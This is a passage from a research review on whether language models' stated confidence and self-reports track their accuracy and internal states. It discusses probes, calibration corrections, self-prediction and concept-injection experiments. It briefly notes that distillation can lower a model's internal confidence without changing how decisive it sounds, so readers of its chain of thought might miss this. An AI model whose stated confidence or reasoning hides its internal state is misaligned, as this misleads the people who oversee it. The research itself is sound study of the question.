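But a sincere mistake would produce much the same result. A person who firmly believes that Feilden was an architect will be less confident in "politician", "priest" and "board game". These cases may therefore show that the model accepts its wrong answer, rather than detecting the error internally without reporting it.

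The conclusion is also limited because Zhao and colleagues set aside cases in which the true answer raised the model's confidence. When they ran the same search on those cases, they found a different set of components, with no overlap between the two sets' top ten. These models therefore seem to have some components that raise confidence in true answers, at least for some questions. The study shows that a confidence-raising circuit exists, but not that it determines every rating.

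Pushing ratings up also harms calibration more than sensitivity, unless so many end up at the top of the scale that they hardly differ.

The researchers weakened the circuit by subtracting an overconfidence direction from its ten main components. On PopQA, the set of questions about subjects of varying fame, this reduced the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Ordinary statistical corrections to the finished ratings did about as well in some cases, but they don't show where the overconfidence arises.

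The corrected ratings may not be better at identifying errors. In Llama, a moderate change gave a calibration error of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. A stronger change improved the calibration error to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score to 0.161. Because the Brier score also depends on how much the ratings vary with accuracy, this suggests that the stronger change made the ratings less informative.

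### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers to measure how often the model was right. They trained one probe to predict this success rate and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

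Both probes worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in the model's success rate, and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variation in its confidence ratings. Each probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, and these weights form a direction. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (a right angle has a cosine of 0). Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the network stores its chance of being right separately from the confidence it outputs.

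The right angle alone doesn't show that the two signals are unrelated. For two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation between their readings is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Suppose two units in the network always rise and fall together, and each probe reads one of them. The probes' directions are at right angles, but their readings match perfectly. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal, and found them about as far apart as random sets. That strengthens the case for separate directions, but an angle still doesn't measure how closely stated confidence follows accuracy from one question to the next.

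Miao and Ungar's models also did a different task from Gemma 3 27B in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. They estimated whether they could solve a problem, without solving it, while Gemma rated an answer it could see. A student can be bad at predicting an exam mark but good at spotting mistakes in a finished paper. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to.

Miao and Ungar compared the direction that separates high confidence ratings from low ones with the direction that separates frequent success from frequent failure. The cosine between these directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, so they partly agreed, but it fell as low as −0.63 when the same prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the network wrongly uses the effort of solving a problem as a sign of success.

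The name may be misleading, because the model hadn't written any reasoning when the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. The joint prompt also told the model to give its rating before solving the problem. The instruction to do both tasks must have been enough to change the activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that writing out a solution makes a later confidence rating worse.

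Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each question, they changed the activations by the amount that should make the model state a confidence equal to the probe's estimate of success. The table shows the calibration errors on mathematics problems, as percentages.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
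| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Token probability was by far the worst guide to accuracy here, though not on trivia. A likely reason is that the solution a model has written out almost completely determines its final answer, so the model can assign that answer a high probability even when an earlier step is wrong.

The correction shows that ratings can be much better calibrated when a probe supplies the level of confidence. But the researchers trained the probe on the model's marked answers, and the corrected model states the probe's estimate. Its rating therefore isn't evidence that the model could have found that estimate by itself.

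The mismatch also appears in the words models use to express confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether how decisive a model sounds matches its internal confidence, and cites earlier work in which even heavy prompt engineering failed to close the gap. It reports that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can change a reasoning model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds. Someone reading the model's chain of thought might therefore not notice that its internal confidence had fallen.

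### What probes leave open

The gap between internal information and stated confidence is especially clear in a small model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions and published his main analysis plan beforehand. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly but reported near-maximum confidence in almost all of its answers.

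| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.55 |
| Spread of probability over possible first tokens | 0.70 |
| Main probe | 0.81 |

The main probe read activations from the last layer at the end of the answer. Cacioli trained six probes in different places, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. Even the worst probe did better than the model's stated confidence, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one.

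Stated confidence had a much higher AUROC in Gemma 3 27B, at 0.71. The larger model also had an easier format. It chose from ten described categories in a separate prompt, while the smaller model gave a percentage along with its answer. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from model size and how much from the format. A result from one small model is therefore a poor guide to how larger models report confidence.

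Kumaran and colleagues found direct evidence that a network may not use the information a probe finds. Their probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from several positions in the prompt, including the token just after the line break. Changing the activations there did not affect the stated confidence. Someone using only probes would have concluded that the confidence signal was in far more of the network than the other experiments support.

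A probe can also succeed by recognising difficult questions. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the activations before the model begins to answer, so it can't detect a mistake in a particular answer. It might learn, for instance, that the model usually fails at geometry. That would help it separate right answers from wrong ones across a mixed test, but not within a set of equally difficult geometry problems.

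A probe's success also doesn't show that the model could put the same information into words. The probe learned from answers marked right or wrong, and the model may have had no comparable training in reporting its errors. A model in this position differs from a person who feels unsure but decides to sound confident, because the person already has access to the feeling.

Cacioli tried to give Gemma 3 4B this kind of training. For each of 2,000 questions, he sampled ten answers and counted how many were right. He then trained the model to state a confidence based on that count, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all were. He calls the count "self-consistency", though it measures how many samples match an answer key, not how many agree with each other.

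Cacioli's planned version of the training failed. It used only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all of the examples taught it to report high confidence. The AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. He then included the questions that the model usually got wrong, which he hadn't planned to do, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A second model, trained with the same confidence values assigned to questions at random, reached only 0.50, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

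The successful version almost always reported either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77%. Its reported confidence now separated many right answers from wrong ones, but was too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because the new training included the model's own wrong answers. Part of the higher AUROC could therefore come from a change in how it answered rather than from better access to a signal it already had.

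On multiple-choice questions that weren't part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy on those questions also rose, from 54% to 77%, so some of the AUROC gain may have come from the questions becoming easier for the model.

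## Whether self-report draws on anything an outside observer lacks

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without having met the students, because some questions are harder than others. Similarly, a language model that reports low confidence on an obscure question may only be recognising the kind of question that language models get wrong. Its rating would still help someone decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't show that the model has access to its own states.

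A language model has privileged access to itself if it can get information about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from the same inputs. An accurate self-report isn't enough to establish this, so researchers compare the model's reports about itself with the guesses of an outsider, usually another language model or a simple classifier.

### Confidence that fits any model

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence draws on anything an outside observer lacks. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, without solving a question, what it in particular can do on that question, beyond what models in general would predict. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, academic subjects, contract law, scientific programming and two levels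 of competition mathematics.

Before each model attempted a question, the researchers asked whether it could answer correctly without help, such as a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The model gave a brief reason and then said yes or no. On every subject except law, the researchers also showed the model the help, told it that it had answered correctly, and asked whether it could have done so without the help.

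Their main measure is pairwise calibration, which tests whether the more confident of two models tends to do better on a given question. In this invented example, two models answer eight questions.

| Questions | A expects to succeed | B expects to succeed | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy ones | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| Three hard ones | No | No | Wrong | Wrong |
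| Question 7 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| Question 8 | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |

Each model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, but it predicts the other model's results equally well. Almost all of their apparent self-knowledge comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. On the two questions where their confidence differs, the more confident model does better on one and worse on the other.

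To turn this into a number, Moran and Whiting subtract B's confidence from A's on each question, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and do the same for their results. They then compare the questions two at a time. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the question with the larger confidence difference also has the larger result difference, and $D$ is the number in which it has the smaller one, the measure is

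$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{P_{\text{conf}}\,P_{\text{result}}}}$$

where $P_{\text{conf}}$ and $P_{\text{result}}$ are the numbers of pairs that differ in confidence difference and in result difference. In the example, question 7 adds six pairs to $C$ and question 8 adds six to $D$, so $\tau$ is 0. If question 8 had gone the same way as question 7, $\tau$ would be 1.

For the real models, $\tau$ averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics, both statistically significant but tiny. The researchers also calculated what $\tau$ would be if each model's confidence matched its results as well as before, but the models no longer found the same questions hard. That value was much higher than the observed one on every subject except the easier mathematics, which suggests that the models share most of their calibration.

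The small remaining effect could arise without a model knowing its own strengths. Suppose two models rank questions by difficulty in the same way, but the better one says yes to easy and medium questions and the weaker one only to easy questions. The better model will be more confident and more accurate on the medium questions, which gives a positive $\tau$. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, $\tau$ disappeared on every subject except the easier mathematics. That comparison uses fewer pairs of models, so it could miss a very small effect.

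On the easier mathematics, the signal was concentrated in pairs that matched a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one (median $\tau$ of 0.129). This exception seems to arise because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it while writing their reason and then reported how the attempt had gone. The researchers exclude this because they want to measure how well a model can predict its ability before attempting a problem. That distinction doesn't matter to a person relying on the confidence rating.

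### How much the shared scale explains

Moran and Whiting argue that models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how hard a question must be before they say no. The evidence is strongest for general knowledge, where a single factor explains about 55% of the variation in confidence. It is weaker for contract law, where a second factor explains nearly as much as the first (31% versus 36%). The method's assumptions did not hold for mathematics and programming.

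The shared scale is also a rough guide to accuracy. On general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale built from the models' results. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed in their confidence or their results.

The researchers also asked one or two typical models per subject the same confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as a finer measure of confidence. They compared this measure with the average of all the models' yes-or-no answers, and with a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's written reason, such as hedging words. The table gives each measure's AUROC for predicting the named model's results.

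| Subject | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Contract law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
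| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average of all the models predicted a model's results at least about as well as its own confidence did. But averaging cancels out the quirks of individual models, so the average can predict better even if each model's confidence draws on information about itself that the others lack. A better test would be whether adding a model's own confidence to the average improves the prediction. The classifier, like a probe, had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong.

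The main comparison also used a single yes or no from each model. A model with a 55% chance of success and one with a 95% chance would both answer yes. The comparison could therefore have missed some individual self-knowledge, especially about degrees of confidence.

A more important limit is that no model rated an answer it had just given, whereas Gemma did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. These results therefore provide little evidence about ratings of finished answers. Such ratings don't necessarily show privileged access, because another model could read the same answer and also doubt it.

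Confidence based on how hard a question is for models in general can still help someone using one model decide which answers to check first. Such confidence is a poor basis for choosing between two models that disagree.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

The evidence for privileged access is better when the question is what a model would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts, and had them reply without a chain of thought. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers checked the reply by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation.

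Before any training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the first model's examples. If the examples were the only source of information, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself.

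| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than another model did, so the difference can't come from one being more capable. More training wouldn't have helped GPT-4o predict Llama much better, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage, however, was less than one percentage point.

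The models could also predict how their answers would vary. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. In a test with lists of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in predicting such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training another model on Llama's behaviour reduced its error only to 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples gave only the most likely answer and no probabilities.

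In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where this training changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So it wasn't just repeating facts about itself that it had memorised before the training.

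The models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% and 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out the answer they would give to the imaginary prompt and then the requested property of that answer. This would explain the failures on long answers, which a model can't compute before writing its first token.

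Self-simulation would give a model information about its output, but not about how it produces it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict that its answer to 36 + 59 will end in 5 and still wrongly report that it carries the one. So a model's success at predicting its own output is no reason to believe its account of its method.

A model that can predict how much its answers would vary has access to something like agreement among repeated samples, which often separates right answers from wrong ones. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might base its stated confidence on the probability of its likely answer, but they didn't test this. They say Kadavath and colleagues compared how well models predict their own knowledge and each other's, with mixed but generally positive results in models about as capable as GPT-3. Confidence based on how much a model expects its answers to vary would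 miss mistakes the model makes consistently, as agreement among samples does.

### Comparison with a near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so each might predict itself better simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and propose a stricter comparison. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

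They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature. As in Chen and Jumelet's study, they compared a model's sentence probabilities with its answers to questions about which sentence was better. They measured the model's direct preference as the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, and the preference in its answers similarly, from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They then tested whether model A's answers matched A's direct preferences more closely than those of another model, B. To leave room for differences between models, they used only the 294 pairs of sentences on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

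The models scored well above chance by both methods, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own sentence probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's answers correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model. When the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

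Song and colleagues got the same result with a simpler task, in which models chose which of two words should come next in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense and random strings have no correct next word that could lead every model to the same choice, so they should give a model more opportunity to show knowledge of its own preferences. The models' answers about themselves still showed no advantage.

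They point out that Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves, while their own models had no such training. The two results are compatible if training brings out or creates the ability to self-predict. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is also a partial near-twin test, because the old and new versions are closely related. A full test would require training the old version to predict the new one.

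The failure to find privileged access is also limited evidence, because the models' answers were so weakly related to any model's probabilities that a small advantage for self-reports would have been hard to see. Song and colleagues also say that larger commercial models might show privileged access.

Their result is a good reason not to treat a model's answer about a sentence as a reading of the probabilities it uses to write. Similarly, token probabilities explained little of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The answers can still be useful, since the models judged most sentences correctly. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right to study the rules they follow but can't state, but asking a model the same question may draw on different knowledge from what it uses to write.

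### Concepts inserted into the network

Another approach is to change a model's activations and test whether it can detect the change. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials he added a pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on the others he added nothing.

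Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of such trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the details of its description beyond the detection and the concept's name.

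An outsider who sees only the prompt can't tell whether someone has injected a concept into the model's activations, so a model's reports of such injections meet the condition of privileged access. It is also hard to see how the injected concept could produce the report without the model detecting anything. A pattern for capital letters might make a model write about capital letters, but it has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought.

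Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts it hadn't been trained on. Without such training, naming may be much less reliable. Lederman and Mahowald found that models detected something unusual but often couldn't identify the concept, and gave common words instead.

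Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what the models were detecting. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting a change to its activations in particular.

They added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on normal trials and reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection, but it reported one on 48.5% of trials where only the prompt had changed. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also falsely reported injections in response to these prompts.

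The models didn't do much better when they had a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's replies under one wording of the instructions.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Changed the activations | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

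Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed changed activations to the prompt almost as often as it correctly reported an injection. Its replies did distinguish the two slightly. When Llama reported either kind of interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a changed prompt. That difference is small, and the researchers had chosen the injection settings that gave the most correct reports. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models might still be able to tell an injection from a changed prompt.

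A model could still lower its confidence when it senses that its state is unusual, even if it doesn't know the cause. People in the grammar experiments could likewise doubt a string that felt unfamiliar without knowing why it did. But if a model can't tell whether a concept came from the prompt or from a direct change to its activations, its explanations of why it gave an answer are unreliable.

### How easy the task may be

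A model may also need less access to its own internal states to report a change in them than it seems. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, changed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe to identify that sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answers.

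The experiment used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from different stages of training, and added a pattern four times as large as a typical activation. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, so the model had learned to report the location without any post-training.

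The probe also scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. Changing one sentence leaves a trace in later activations simply because of how these networks pass information along. A model could learn to report that trace without any wider ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

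Accuracy also depended heavily on which layer they altered. The released model scored 89.6% when they altered the first layer but only 37.7% for the seventh. Failing one version of such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report changes at all.

### Labels that an outsider can read from the text

Some tests appear to require information that only the model has, but can be passed without it. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations. It then had to predict the labels of new sentences. It succeeded, which seemed to show that it could monitor those activations.

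Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, and these classifiers predicted one type of label at least as well as the model did. Another type of label was based on whether a sentence describes something unethical. When the researchers replaced these labels with ones that still came from the model's activations but had no connection to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

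Researchers found a similar problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it. For instance, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might read that the capital is Rome. The labels sorted the strength of each belief, as measured from the model's activations, into three levels.

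| | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the original belief, model's own prediction | 46% | 48% |
| Strength of the original belief, classifier | 50% | 57% |
| Strength of the contradicting belief, model's own prediction | 54% | 42% |
| Strength of the contradicting belief, classifier | 55% | 50% |

The classifier received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a false statement. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. If so, a model could use the familiarity of the names to predict how firmly it holds a belief, and an outside observer could do the same.

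The same check applies to confidence. If a classifier that sees only the question predicts a model's errors as well as the model's own rating does, the rating is no evidence that the model has access to its own internal workings. The rating can still be accurate, and most users have no such classifier to consult instead.

### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A network that judges whether a film review is positive uses its hidden states to do so, but nobody would call that introspection.

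They illustrate the difference with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could be accurate, and an outsider who sees only the prompt couldn't match it. But it works like a thermostat, and we needn't suppose that it represents the activations as its own. A model's report of an injected thought could come from an equally simple mechanism.

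By this standard, self-simulation isn't introspection, because a model only has to compute its next word to predict it. Plunkett and colleagues found that models can accurately report their decision weights, but this doesn't settle whether the models introspect, because the reports could come from a process other than the one that makes the choices.

A report's accuracy can't show whether it meets the second condition, because both kinds of mechanism can produce the same words. Singh and colleagues suggest looking inside the network for a signal that covers many kinds of abnormal processing, that the network uses to hedge or correct itself, and that researchers can distinguish from simpler cues such as the size of the activations. They acknowledge having no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Some philosophers hold that people know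 their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's, and on that view introspection is easier to achieve.

In signal detection theory, confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer, so it can track accuracy even if the subject has no separate representation of its own reliability. A model that can't state the rule it uses to label examples could therefore still have useful confidence in those labels, even if models don't introspect.

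A model needs more information to explain its method than to judge whether its answer is right. The strength of the evidence may indicate that "valid" is probably the right label for a string, but not whether the network relied on doubled letters or on resemblance to an earlier string. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may give the right reason by relying on general knowledge, and models may do the same. To show that a model's explanation draws on its own processing, researchers would have to check that the explanation changes when the method changes, even if the answers stay the same.

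Researchers could also test whether a model's confidence in labels it cannot explain involves privileged access. They could train two nearly identical models on the same labelled strings, then have each model rate its confidence in its own labels and in the other's. If the models were equally accurate, but one model's ratings identified its own errors better than the other model's ratings did, that model would be using information that even a very similar observer lacked.
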